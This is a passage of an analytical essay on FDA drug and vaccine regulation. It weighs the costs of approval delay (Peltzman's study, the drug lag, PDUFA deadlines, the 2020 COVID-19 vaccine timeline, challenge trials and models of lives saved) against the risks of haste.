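In a 1973 study that the critics still cite, Sam Peltzman examined the 1962 law requiring proof that a drug works. He used trends in the drug market to project how many new drugs would have appeared without it. Mulligan summarises the result as a fall from 41 new drugs a year to 16, or about 60%. As a check, Peltzman compared the United States with Britain, which had no such requirement, and found a 54% fall relative to British introductions. The comparison helps rule out a worldwide shortage of new ideas as the cause, since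 that should have affected both countries.

Congress wanted the law to keep out drugs that didn't work, so a fall in new drugs was partly intended. The 25 missing drugs a year are a loss only to the extent that they would have worked. Peltzman tried to find out whether they would have by looking at which drugs the American Medical Association's evaluators called ineffective, and at whether doctors stopped prescribing new drugs as they gained experience with them.

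Ineffective drugs were more common before 1963, and they lost market share after their introduction. But they made up a slightly larger share of drug sales after the law than before it, and new drugs as a whole did not keep their sales any better once the FDA was certifying them. Peltzman concluded that the law had screened out few bad drugs, and that its net cost to consumers was comparable to a 5 to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

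The sales test assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works. Often they can't, because many patients recover without treatment and others get worse despite effective treatment. This is why regulators ask for controlled trials. The government's review of drugs approved before 1962 found many more ineffective drugs than Peltzman's argument would suggest. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of the 3,443 products it had dealt with, about 31%, not to be effective.

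Even if 31% of the 25 missing drugs would have been useless, the country still lost about 17 effective ones a year. The true number is probably lower, because the drugs that companies abandoned when standards rose were presumably weaker than average. Many would also have been variations on existing drugs, so patients would have lost little without them. FDA officials argued in the 1970s that the number of important new drugs had held steady and that the decline was mainly in minor ones. Counting new drugs can't show whether they were right, because a tenth sedative counts as much as the first treatment for a fatal disease.

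### The drug lag and beta blockers

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared individual drugs instead. In a 1973 paper he listed the new medicines that reached Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Those that reached both countries more often arrived in Britain first. This gap became known as the drug lag.

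Britain is a useful comparison because its doctors treated similar patients for the same diseases. But a drug can be late because its manufacturer applied late, and an extra drug helps only if it does something the others don't. To argue that the lag killed people, critics had to cite particular drugs that saved lives, and they usually cited beta blockers.

Wardell estimated in 1978 that practolol, one of these drugs, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. The estimate drew on evidence that practolol reduced deaths after a heart attack. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes, blinding a few, and caused scarring inside the abdomen that was sometimes fatal. Its manufacturer had withdrawn it from general use in Britain by 1976. Wardell's example of the harm of delay therefore also shows that doctors may not recognise a serious side effect until a drug has been on sale for years.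 A drug that blinds a few people may still save thousands, but other beta blockers offered a similar benefit without this particular harm.

Williams's estimate of 100,000 deaths depends on when the delay began. It multiplies the FDA's figure of 17,000 lives a year by about six years. Small trials of beta blockers had suggested a benefit by 1974. The large Norwegian trial of one of them, timolol, appeared in April 1981, and the FDA approved the drug for heart attack patients about seven months later. If the delay began only when that stronger evidence was available, it led to at most 10,000 deaths. Critics can fairly reply that the agency's worries about cancer in animals discouraged companies from gathering such evidence sooner. Still, the larger figure is right only if a careful regulator would have been convinced by the mid-1970s.

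### Faster reviews after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines for most applications, initially 12 months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one. Reviews became much faster, which gave economists a chance to study the effects of speeding up approval.

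In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients and companies gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years from having drugs on sale earlier. To estimate the harm, they took every drug submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They assumed that the reform was to blame for all of these drugs and that none of them had helped anyone. That gave a loss of at most 56,000 life-years, so the benefits were at least two and a half times the harm.

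The 56,000 figure uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions about withdrawn drugs, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Philipson and colleagues derived the larger figures indirectly, by estimating the economic value of earlier sales at $14 billion to $31 billion and dividing by $100,000 per life-year, rather than by counting patients who lived longer. A drug that sold well would count as a large health benefit even if it did nothing, so the method can't show whether the FDA approved more useless drugs.

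*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction* also defends the reform, arguing that withdrawals rose only because approvals did and that the share of drugs withdrawn stayed the same. There could still be a problem if the withdrawals were concentrated among drugs that reviewers had rushed.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for such a problem in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that approvals now bunched in the weeks before a deadline, and compared drugs approved in the last two months with drugs approved at other times:

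| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinues at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs run into such trouble, and a few errors in the data could change the result. FDA staff wrote to the journal that the data did contain errors, and that they found no significant difference when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and maintained that approvals close to a deadline were riskier. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a fuller analysis that again linked these approvals to more withdrawals and safety alerts.

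If the link is real, haste could explain it. But reviewers may also finish easy applications early and struggle with doubtful ones until the deadline, in which case the drugs would have been riskier anyway. The study also can't show whether the deadlines did more harm than good overall, because it doesn't count the patients who benefited from faster approval. Two other studies from 2008 had different results on review speed itself. Mary Olson found that faster reviews were associated with more reports of serious side effects, while Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang did not find this.

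The bunching suggests that fear of side effects does not override every other concern. Missing a deadline was embarrassing for the FDA and could anger the companies and members of Congress on whom its funding depended. Officials responded to this visible penalty for delay, and safety may have suffered as a result.

### Whether vaccine deaths should count for more

If officials do treat a death from a vaccine as worse than a death from delay, they might be right to. Many philosophers hold that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. Vaccines also go to healthy people, who could lose decades of life, whereas a patient with advanced cancer may have little to lose from a bad drug. And the people a vaccine kills usually would not have died of the disease, so the benefit to others doesn't compensate them.

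Baron's reply starts from what people would want done to themselves. He imagines a girl who has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease and could take a vaccine that has a 5 in 10,000 chance of killing her. She has good reason to want the vaccine, and no reason to want her doctor to follow a rule against giving it. Experimental subjects who were given this argument largely lost their omission bias. The philosopher Johann Frick makes the related point in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that if a vaccine improves everyone's chances and nobody knows whom it will kill, each person has reason to accept it beforehand, including those it later kills.

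This reply is strong when the vaccine lowers the risk for each recipient, but weaker when it raises the risk for some of them. A healthy 20-year-old, for example, may face less danger from the disease than from a side effect, and vaccinating that person mainly protects others. The moral objection to imposing harm is then serious, but it supports limiting the vaccine to groups that benefit from it rather than making everyone wait.

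Consent also supports approval more than refusal. Refusing to approve a vaccine takes away people's choice to have it, whereas recipients of a product under emergency authorization have a legal right to hear about its risks and decline it. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017) that patients have a right to take unapproved drugs, so a regulator who stops them wrongs them. On that view, refusal is itself a harmful act. The argument from consent is weaker for young children, who can't consent, and for anyone whose employer or school requires the vaccine. Consent also depends on good information, which even the regulator lacks early in a pandemic.

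It is possible to calculate how much a moral difference would matter. Let k be the number of deaths from delay that count as much as one death from the vaccine. The break-even probability becomes

p = D / (D + k·s·H)

The table applies this to the two earlier vaccine examples, with H at 2,000 and s at 80%. The weight of 2 matches the average reluctant subject in Ritov and Baron's experiment. The weight of 5 comes from the ratio that Montazerhodjat and Lo found implicit in the usual standard for drug trials.

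| Weight on a vaccine death (k) | Break-even probability if delay costs 53,000 lives | Break-even probability if delay costs 500 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 24% |
| 2 | 94% | 14% |
| 5 | 87% | 6% |

In the severe pandemic, even the heavier weight barely affects the decision. The regulator would have to count one vaccine death as about 33 deaths from delay before a 50% chance of harm justified waiting. When delay causes only 500 deaths, the weight matters a great deal, and reasonable people with the same evidence but different values could disagree about whether to wait.

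### The FDA's vaccine decisions in 2025 and 2026

Recent vaccine decisions also test the critics' account, though none came at the height of a pandemic. In May 2025 Commissioner Makary and Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's head of vaccines, announced a stricter policy for COVID-19 vaccines. The agency would still accept antibody data for people over 65 and younger people at high risk. For healthy younger people, companies would generally need a new placebo-controlled trial showing that the vaccine prevented illness. That August the agency approved the updated vaccines only for the older and high-risk groups, and ended the remaining emergency authorizations for COVID-19 vaccines.

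This may reflect the caution that critics describe, but it may also reflect the smaller benefit of another dose. By 2025 most healthy young people had some immunity from infection or earlier doses, so another dose would save far fewer lives than the first doses had. With a small D, the break-even formula can favour more testing even if every death counts equally. More testing may be impractical, though, because manufacturers update these vaccines for new variants, and a trial long enough to measure illness may finish after the variant has faded.

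In the same month the FDA suspended the licence of Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, after reports of serious illness in recipients. Both explanations fit this decision too. The victims were identifiable, as the critics' explanation requires, but chikungunya is also rare in the United States, so suspending the vaccine there would lead to few deaths.

The events of November 2025 fit the critics' account less well. Prasad told his staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children, and promised tougher requirements for vaccines generally. He publicised the deaths himself rather than waiting for outsiders to blame the agency, and twelve former FDA commissioners publicly objected to the tougher requirements. Makary, meanwhile, wanted to approve drugs on fewer studies. An agency that generally feared visible harm would have been cautious about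 both drugs and vaccines, so the leaders' particular doubts about vaccines seem a better explanation.

In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, then soon reversed its decision. The refusal drew immediate attention because Moderna made it public. No one could identify the people who might have gone without the vaccine, but Moderna was a named victim and objected openly. The reversal is easier to explain by concern for reputation than by fear of blame for side effects alone, although we can't tell from its speed which objections persuaded the agency.

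In the review that followed, FDA scientists pointed out shortcomings in the data before an advisory meeting in June (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine*). A headline the same day was more optimistic about the review (Kansteiner, 2026, *Amenable FDA review bodes well for Moderna's mRNA flu shot*). The outside advisers then backed the vaccine unanimously (Alvarado, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*), and the FDA approved it in August (CBS News, *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine after initial pushback*).

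In 2026 the agency also approved wider uses for vaccines against RSV (a respiratory virus) and pneumococcal disease, along with several updated COVID-19 vaccines (Parkinson, 2026, *2026 FDA Approvals*). Prasad has since left the FDA, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. But experts quoted in Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine* cautioned against taking Moderna's approval as a sign that the government now favours mRNA vaccines. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cut federal funding for developing them in 2025, so a company deciding whether to begin a new one has to consider the loss of funding as well as the FDA's standards.

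## Where the months went in approving COVID-19 vaccines

The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the American public eleven months after scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the virus. New vaccines usually take years, but critics of the FDA argue that these could have arrived weeks or months sooner. Whether they are right depends on what held up the vaccines at each stage. Several of the delays overlapped, so shortening one would not always have made the vaccines available sooner.

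### The calendar

All dates below are in 2020, and the figures in brackets are days since the previous dated step.

| Step | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic sequence published | 11 January | 11 January |
| Design fixed | Several candidates from late January, final choice in July | 13 January (2) |
| First dose in a human trial | 23 April (103) | 16 March (63) |
| Phase 3 begins | 27 July (95) | 27 July (133) |
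| First efficacy result | 9 November (105) | 16 November (112) |
| Application to the FDA | 20 November (11) | 30 November (14) |
| Advisory committee meets | 10 December (20) | 17 December (17) |
| FDA authorization | 11 December (1) | 18 December (1) |
| First US dose outside a trial | 14 December (3) | 21 December (3) |
| Total | 338 days | 345 days |

Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence appeared, according to The Garrison Center's *Hey, Hey, FDA! How Many Americans Have You Killed Since May?* BioNTech executive Ruben Rizzi told Britain's COVID-19 inquiry that his company, Pfizer's German partner, tested four candidates before settling on one (*Corporate Witness Statement of Ruben Rizzi on Behalf of BioNTech UK Limited*, 2025).

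Britain moved faster than the United States with one vaccine and much more slowly with the other:

| | Pfizer-BioNTech, US | Pfizer-BioNTech, UK | Moderna, US | Moderna, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | 11 December | 1 December | 18 December | 8 January 2021 |
| First dose outside a trial | 14 December | 8 December | 21 December | 7 April 2021 |
| Days between | 3 | 7 | 3 | 89 |

Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine ten days before the United States did, but gave its first dose only six days earlier. (Osborn (2025), Pfizer's former UK head, dates the British authorization to 2 December, the day the government announced it.) Britain then went three months without using Moderna's vaccine after authorizing it, because the government had ordered it late and the doses weren't due until spring.

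### The six months before phase 3

The first 198 days, more than half of the total, passed before either company began its phase 3 trial. The companies used these months to find out whether their vaccines were safe enough to give to thousands of people, and at what dose. BioNTech tested its candidates in rats from March, and the German regulator let it begin human trials based on an interim report. Pfizer and BioNTech used the early trials to choose one candidate, given in two doses 21 days apart.

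A shortage of laboratories could have made this stage much longer. In February, several British contract laboratories told BioNTech that they could not start the animal safety studies before the summer or finish them before December. Rizzi estimates that waiting for them would have added at least nine months. BioNTech found capacity elsewhere, but it also had trouble getting antibodies, swabs and testing machines. Governments could have helped by keeping laboratories and supplies in reserve.

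The most obvious shortcut was to start the large trials sooner, while the small ones were still running. If half the participants in Pfizer's trial had received their first dose by mid-June, they would have had two months of follow-up after their second dose by early September. The objection is that in June the companies didn't know which candidate or dose was best. They might have tested the wrong one on tens of thousands of people, or had to start again. They would also have exposed those people to a vaccine that only a few hundred had taken.

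That risk is real, but money could have reduced it. A company could have run large trials of two candidates and dropped the worse one. Companies and governments were already risking money on this scale on manufacturing. Pfizer spent more than $650 million on equipment and buildings and $300 million on raw materials in 2020 without knowing whether the vaccine would work, according to Osborn. By mid-October, the US government had committed more than $10 billion to developing or manufacturing six vaccines, according to the congressional watchdog GAO.

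### Enrolment, infections and the two-month rule

Once phase 3 began, a company needed enough infections among its volunteers to show that the vaccine worked, and enough follow-up to satisfy the FDA that it was safe.

Pfizer's trial had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus, and nobody could control how fast that happened. In the autumn, when Pfizer had not announced a result as early as expected, Drug Discovery and Development suggested that infections might be slower than planned, or that volunteers might be catching the virus less often than other people. More volunteers produce more infections, and in September Pfizer proposed expanding its trial from about 30,000 people to 44,000. By November the virus was spreading so quickly that the trial went from 94 cases to 170 in under two weeks.

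The wait for safety data came from the FDA's requirement that trials follow at least half of their participants for two months after the last dose. The agency published the requirement in October, over objections from the White House. It reasoned that vaccine side effects generally begin within about six weeks. It also wanted to know that protection lasted beyond the first few weeks, when the immune response is strongest.

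Politics also made the agency more careful. In June, two physicians at the University of Pennsylvania, Ezekiel Emanuel and Paul Offit, had warned that President Trump might release a substandard vaccine just before the November election. *COVID-19 vaccines*, a history critical of such warnings, recounts that Emanuel and Offit pointed to two rotavirus vaccines. Each maker had tested its own on more than 60,000 children over at least four years.

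Pfizer announced on 18 November that it had met the two-month requirement. Half of its participants had therefore received their second dose by about mid-September, and their first by late August, a month into the trial. If everyone had joined on the first day, the trial would have met the requirement on about 17 October. So roughly a month of the wait for safety data came from the pace of enrolment, which the companies could have increased by adding trial sites.

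The volunteers who can be enrolled fastest are not always the ones a trial needs. Moderna slowed enrolment in September to recruit more Black and Hispanic participants, whose communities COVID-19 had hit especially hard.

The two-month rule was good for catching fairly common side effects that took several weeks to appear. It did little to catch rare ones that appeared within days, because following the same people for longer doesn't add new recipients.

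### From 32 cases to 94

Pfizer originally planned to look at its results after 32 volunteers had fallen ill. The vaccine would have passed if no more than six of them were in the vaccine group, an efficacy of at least about 77%. Some experts thought 32 cases were far too few for a vaccine that billions of people might take.

The companies never did this analysis. According to STAT's *Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech is strongly effective* (2020), they decided in late October that they wanted to drop it, and told their laboratory to store samples from sick volunteers instead of testing them. The FDA knew about this, and agreed with the companies on a new minimum of 62 cases. Testing resumed on 4 November, the day after the election. By then there were 94 cases. An independent committee reviewed the results on Sunday 8 November, and the companies announced the next day that the vaccine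 was more than 90% effective.

STAT concluded that the original plan would probably have produced a result in October. That result would almost certainly have been positive, because with a 95% effective vaccine, only one or two of the first 32 cases would be expected in the vaccine group. Two cases in that group would have given an estimated efficacy of 93%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 99%. The final analysis, with 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, had an interval of 90% to 98%.

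The larger number of cases therefore did little to change the conclusion that the vaccine worked, but it helped answer more detailed questions. By 18 November, Pfizer (2020) could report efficacy of over 94% in people over 65, the group that most needed the vaccine. A handful of cases in older volunteers would not have been enough to establish this.

Responsibility for the change is disputed. Pfizer (2020) announced that the companies had elected to drop the early analysis "after discussion with the FDA", so it is unclear who wanted the change most. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) pursued a more serious allegation. The drug company GSK had told the committee that Philip Dormitzer, a former head of vaccine research at Pfizer, said three senior Pfizer executives were involved in deliberately slowing the testing until after the election. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells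 Congress He Didn’t Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025), Dormitzer said it was a "false conspiracy theory" that he and his colleagues had tried to stop Trump from winning. Aboulenein and Erman report that he has also said people misinterpreted his comments.

The committee got the allegation second-hand, from a company repeating what Dormitzer supposedly said. Even if it were true, the slower testing probably would not have delayed the vaccine, because Pfizer could not apply until it met the two-month rule in mid-November, whether its efficacy result came in October or on 9 November. An earlier result would have sped up approval only if the FDA had accepted less follow-up.

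### What the regulators did with the data

The FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 21 days after receiving the application, and Moderna's after 18 days. In that time its staff reanalysed the trial data, wrote a public assessment and put it before an advisory committee of outside experts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Commissioner Stephen Hahn had promised senators that the committee and the public would see the data. The committee voted 17 to 4 in favour of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with one abstention. By then the White House was pressing the agency to finish, according to CIDRAP's *White House pressures FDA on COVID vaccine*.

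Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), judged the same trial and finished ten days sooner. Its chief executive, June Raine, explained how in a statement to the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2025). The MHRA normally waits for a complete application and then takes about 210 days. In 2020 it used a "rolling review", in which companies sent each set of data as soon as it was ready. The MHRA aimed to finish checking the factories, the animal studies and the product's quality before the final trial results arrived, so that only those results remained to be checked.

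The MHRA's review took 58 days from the first data in early October, compared with 21 days for the FDA's. Most of the MHRA's review took place while the trial was still running. Britain authorized the vaccine 13 days after the final efficacy result, and the United States authorized it after 23.

According to Raine's statement, the method's disadvantages were that assessors often had to read the same data several times as new sets came in, and that the reviews needed more staff and closer management. She recommends it for pandemics and other urgent cases rather than for everything. Starmer (2026) told Parliament that the chair of the British inquiry later recognised that the country had authorised vaccines and treatments "at unprecedented speed".

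The FDA could probably have saved a week or so by working in the same way and holding its public meeting sooner. The meeting let outsiders question the evidence before millions of people took the vaccine, but that doesn't justify waiting 20 days to hold it.

### Whether an October rollout was possible

Some critics think the vaccine could have been available by the end of October. The economist Garett Jones had argued that releasing it a few weeks earlier would have saved many American lives. Brendan Borrell, a journalist who wrote a book about the vaccine race, replied to Jones in The Atlantic and rejected the claim that it could have been available by the end of October.

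In a passage reprinted by Hot Air, Borrell calls the October timeline unrealistic. The FDA was reviewing a new vaccine for a new disease, based on a technology no regulator had authorized before, and he doubts it could have cut its review by more than a week. He also doubts there were enough doses. In late September, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, expected to have hundreds of thousands ready in October and a few million in November, but production grew more slowly than he had hoped. Borrell concludes that the FDA's safety requirement delayed the rollout by two to three weeks at most.

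His own dates suggest slightly more. He says that without the requirement, vaccination might have begun in the third week of November, 23 to 29 days before 14 December.

The shortage of doses is good evidence that a mass rollout could not have happened in October, but weaker evidence that an earlier start would have been pointless. About 1.4 million Americans lived in nursing homes, so giving each of them two doses would have taken about 2.8 million. A few million doses in November, if Pfizer had managed to produce them, could have covered most of the people at greatest risk. But earlier authorization would not have sped up production. Supply took about four months to catch up with demand, so most people outside the first groups would still have had to wait.

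### Compassionate use in nursing homes

A narrower shortcut would also have suited the small supply. Doctors could have given the vaccine to nursing-home residents under a compassionate use programme while the trials continued. Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* quotes Borrell's account. According to Peter Marks, then the FDA's head of vaccines, the White House coronavirus coordinator Deborah Birx asked Hahn and Anthony Fauci to encourage Pfizer and Moderna to apply. No such programme went ahead.

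One objection to offering the vaccine outside the trials is that people would leave the trials or refuse to join. According to Osborn, Pfizer lost much of its comparison group after authorization because so many volunteers in the placebo group wanted the real vaccine. But few trial volunteers lived in nursing homes, so a programme limited to nursing home residents should have done much less damage to the trials.

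A better objection concerns safety. Many nursing-home residents die in any given month, so some would have died shortly after vaccination by coincidence. Without a placebo group, doctors would have struggled to tell these deaths from deaths caused by the vaccine. The trials also had little evidence about very frail people. But the virus was so dangerous to these residents that even a vaccine with worrying side effects might have been worth taking. Compassionate use made more sense in November, after the first efficacy result, than it would have in the summer.

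### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for infections to happen by chance. In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed replacing ordinary phase 3 trials with challenge trials.

Researchers would first give small groups of unvaccinated volunteers increasing amounts of virus until they found a dose that infected most of them without making them sicker than a natural infection would. Eyal and colleagues expected this to take several weeks, and suggested starting before any vaccine was ready to test. Researchers would then randomly assign about 100 new volunteers to the vaccine or a placebo, wait for the vaccine to take effect, expose them all to the virus and measure how many became infected or how much virus they carried.

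With doses three weeks apart, the vaccine part of the trial would take about two months. If such a trial had begun in late July, when phase 3 did, it could have produced a result by late September, about six weeks before Pfizer's.

The volunteers would be healthy people aged 20 to 45, because COVID-19 was much less dangerous to them. But older people often respond less well to vaccines, so a trial in younger people can't show directly whether a vaccine protects older ones. Eyal and colleagues suggested comparing the immune responses of the two groups. That helps only if researchers know which immune response protects people, and in 2020 they didn't.

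A trial of 100 people also gives almost no information about side effects. The proposal therefore included a separate study, lasting several months, in which at least 3,000 people, including the elderly and the chronically ill, would receive the vaccine. Even if no side effects appeared, the study would rule out only risks above about 1 in 1,000, which is much weaker reassurance than a full phase 3 trial gives.

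This safety study limits how much time a challenge trial could have saved. Even with proof of efficacy in September, Pfizer would have had to wait until mid-November to meet the two-month rule. The challenge trial would have sped up authorization only if the safety study had started earlier or enrolled faster, or if the FDA had accepted less follow-up.

The ethical objection is that researchers would be giving healthy people a potentially fatal disease with no reliable treatment. Eyal and colleagues reply that society already lets people take risks for others, as volunteer firefighters and living organ donors do, provided they understand and consent. They add that many volunteers would catch the virus anyway, so the trial might add little to their risk. Unlike the argument from consent, this second argument gets weaker the sooner a vaccine is expected, because a volunteer who stays at home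 may avoid infection until the vaccine arrives.

Some researchers feared that a vaccine might make the disease worse, as vaccines for related viruses had done in animals. The proposal had a safety advantage here, because researchers could infect volunteers in small groups, one after another, and discover such an effect after harming only a few people.

Britain's experience suggests that setting up a challenge trial takes longer than several weeks. The government announced funding for a COVID-19 challenge study in October 2020, and researchers infected the first volunteers in March 2021, three months after the public began receiving vaccines. Challenge trials might have been useful in 2020, but researchers would have had to begin preparing in the spring, when they knew least about the disease.

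### Which days were regulatory delay

Under a strict definition, a day counts as regulatory delay only if the company had doses and evidence that the vaccine worked, and the regulator's rules or procedures were all that kept people from getting it. For Pfizer, this period lasted 32 days, from the first efficacy result on 9 November to authorization on 11 December. Follow-up and preparing the application took 11 days, and review took 21. Moderna's period was also 32 days, with 14 for follow-up and the application and 18 for review.

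A regulator needs some time to check a vaccine, so not all of these days were avoidable. Britain's example suggests that the FDA could have reviewed Pfizer's vaccine about ten days faster. A shorter follow-up rule could have saved another 11 days before the application, for a total of about three weeks, close to Borrell's estimate.

Dropping the 32-case analysis could add up to about two more weeks, but only if the FDA would have accepted an application in October with less safety data. Pfizer shares responsibility for those days because it chose to drop the analysis and leave the samples untested. The remaining ten months went to developing the vaccine, testing it in small groups, recruiting volunteers and waiting for some of them to fall ill.

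## Estimates of the lives earlier COVID-19 vaccines would have saved

The FDA could probably have authorized Pfizer's vaccine about three weeks sooner than it did. Nobody can observe a winter in which vaccination began in November, so every estimate of the deaths caused by the delay relies on a counterfactual model, which calculates or simulates what would have happened under a different decision. Published estimates of how many American lives would have been saved by starting vaccination about a month earlier range from 17,000 to more than 100,000.

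### Daily deaths times days of delay

The simplest method multiplies the daily death toll by the length of the delay. The economist Tyler Cowen used it in December 2020 in *How many lives will be saved if the FDA had moved faster?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He imagined the FDA postponing its advisory meeting from 10 December to 10 January. About 2,600 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19, which he rounded down to 2,000. Over 30 days, that comes to 60,000 deaths.

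Tabarrok argued in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Math of FDA Delay* that delaying vaccination by a day adds a full day's deaths, even though a vaccine can't protect everyone on its first day. Many people had objected that the gradual rollout would make the toll smaller. Suppose 2,000 people are dying each day, and the vaccine protects half the population on the first day and everyone from the second. If vaccination starts today, 1,000 people die today and nobody dies after that. If it starts tomorrow, 2,000 people die today and 1,000 tomorrow. The delay causes 2,000 more deaths, the same number as if the vaccine had reached everybody at once. A slower rollout spreads the extra deaths over more days but hardly changes the total, provided that the delay moves every stage of the rollout by the same amount.

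Garett Jones's figure is higher. Marginal Revolution quotes his view that releasing a vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved "at least 100,000 American lives". At 2,600 deaths a day, it takes 38 days to reach 100,000. Jones's figure is therefore right only if the delay was longer than a few weeks or each day of delay led to more than 2,600 deaths. The second could be true because vaccinated people infect fewer others, an effect that simple multiplication leaves out. Brendan Borrell, who quoted Jones in The Atlantic, thought the true number was unknown.

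### When the rollout does not simply shift

Cowen pointed out that some processes start when a vaccine is approved, while others follow the calendar. Hiring people to give injections mostly starts with approval. Winter comes regardless of the approval date, and manufacturing also follows the calendar to some extent.

Suppose a factory makes a million vaccine doses a week, even before approval, and each person needs one dose. With immediate approval, a million people are vaccinated each week. If approval comes three weeks later, three million doses are waiting, and if clinics can use them quickly, the delayed rollout soon catches up. After that, people are vaccinated on the same day as they would have been with immediate approval, so the delay harms only the first three million people and those they might infect.

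Tabarrok doubted this possibility because he thought millions of doses were ready in late October. Pfizer's chief executive had expected only hundreds of thousands by then. If Pfizer was right, the multiplication overstates the deaths caused by part of the wait, because the company was still making the doses people would have needed. Vaccinating the first three million people matters a great deal, though, when they are the oldest and frailest in the country.

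Waves of infection also change the calculation. When daily deaths vary, the number of lives lost to a one-day delay is the average daily deaths over the period in which people gain protection, multiplied by the share of deaths that the vaccine eventually prevents. Suppose the disease would kill 2,000 people a day for two months and then 500 a day, and that protection builds steadily over a four-month rollout until the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths. A one-day delay then leads to 0.9 × 1,250, or 1,125, more deaths. If the people most at risk are vaccinated first, so that two thirds of the protection arrives in the first two months, the figure rises to 1,350. Both figures are well below the 2,000 daily deaths when the rollout began.

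Daily COVID-19 deaths in the United States fell during the vaccine rollout. The country recorded about 246,000 deaths in the first half of 2021, or some 1,360 a day, about half the rate when Cowen wrote. The vaccines themselves caused some of that fall.

Vaccine protection also wanes, and people vaccinated earlier lose it earlier. *Assessing the impact of Australia's mass vaccination campaigns* simulates a campaign that reached everyone by the end of July 2021. It would have averted 930 deaths if protection lasted, but only 440 if protection waned. Most of those 440 deaths would have been in the Delta wave, and the faster campaign would have come just in time for it.

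### A model of the United States and Britain

A 2023 model of the epidemics in the United States and Britain includes waves of infection, waning immunity and, roughly, vaccine supply. It adapts the model that Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) used in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* to estimate how many lives vaccines saved worldwide. The work was funded by 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for human challenge trials and so had an interest in showing that speed saves lives.

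The model divides each population by age and stage of infection. People start out susceptible, become infected, and then recover or die. The model also tracks how many doses they have had and whether the protection has worn off. On average, immunity lasts about 250 days after an infection and about 150 days after vaccination. Vaccinated people are less likely to catch the virus, fall seriously ill or infect others.

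Nobody knows the exact values for these effects, so the modellers drew 100 sets of plausible ones. For each set, they estimated how readily the virus must have spread over time to cause the deaths each country recorded up to January 2022. They then reran the model with vaccination 30, 60 or 90 days earlier and everything else unchanged. The fall in deaths is their estimate of the lives earlier vaccination would have saved.

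They chose 90 days as the longest acceleration because, on an optimistic timetable, large safety trials that began in the spring could have met the FDA's two-month rule by late August. With quick proof that a vaccine worked, approval might have followed in September. They didn't try to show that any particular reform would have achieved this. These are the average results:

| Deaths averted | 30 days earlier | 90 days earlier |
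|---|---|---|
| United States, to 1 July 2021 | 53,000 | 130,000 |
| United Kingdom, to 1 July 2021 | 10,000 | 48,000 |
| United States, to 1 January 2022 | 45,000 | 65,000 |
| United Kingdom, to 1 January 2022 | 8,000 | 65,000 |

For the United States and a 30-day acceleration, the July figure is about 1,770 lives for each day gained, close to Cowen's 2,000. Over 90 days, his multiplication would give 180,000 lives, compared with the model's 130,000. Fewer Americans were dying in the autumn than in January, so protection gained in the autumn prevented fewer deaths at first. Doses also run short in the model's 90-day scenario.

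Britain shows the opposite pattern. Each of the first 30 days of earlier vaccination saves about 330 lives, and each of the next 60 saves about 630. Infections were already climbing steeply in December, and deaths peaked sharply early in the new year. Starting in early November would therefore have protected far fewer people before the peak than starting in September. The number of lives lost to a day's delay depends heavily on when the next wave arrives, which regulators don't know in advance.

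The ranges around these averages are wide. The upper end of the model's 95% interval in the 90-day scenario is 170,000 lives saved in the United States and 67,000 in Britain. The lower end in the 30-day scenario is 45,000 in the United States and 6,000 in Britain. These intervals reflect only uncertainty about how well the vaccines work and how long protection lasts. Fitting the model to excess deaths (all deaths above the normal level) instead of recorded COVID-19 deaths lowers the American range to 44,000–120,000 and the British range to 6,300–32,000.

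The paper's rates per person are worth checking before use. The main text gives the American range as 1.6 to 7.1 deaths averted per 10,000 people, but 7.1 is the British maximum. The American maximum of 130,000 deaths averted, in a population of about 330 million, is about 4 per 10,000, which matches the abstract.

### Deaths that come back later

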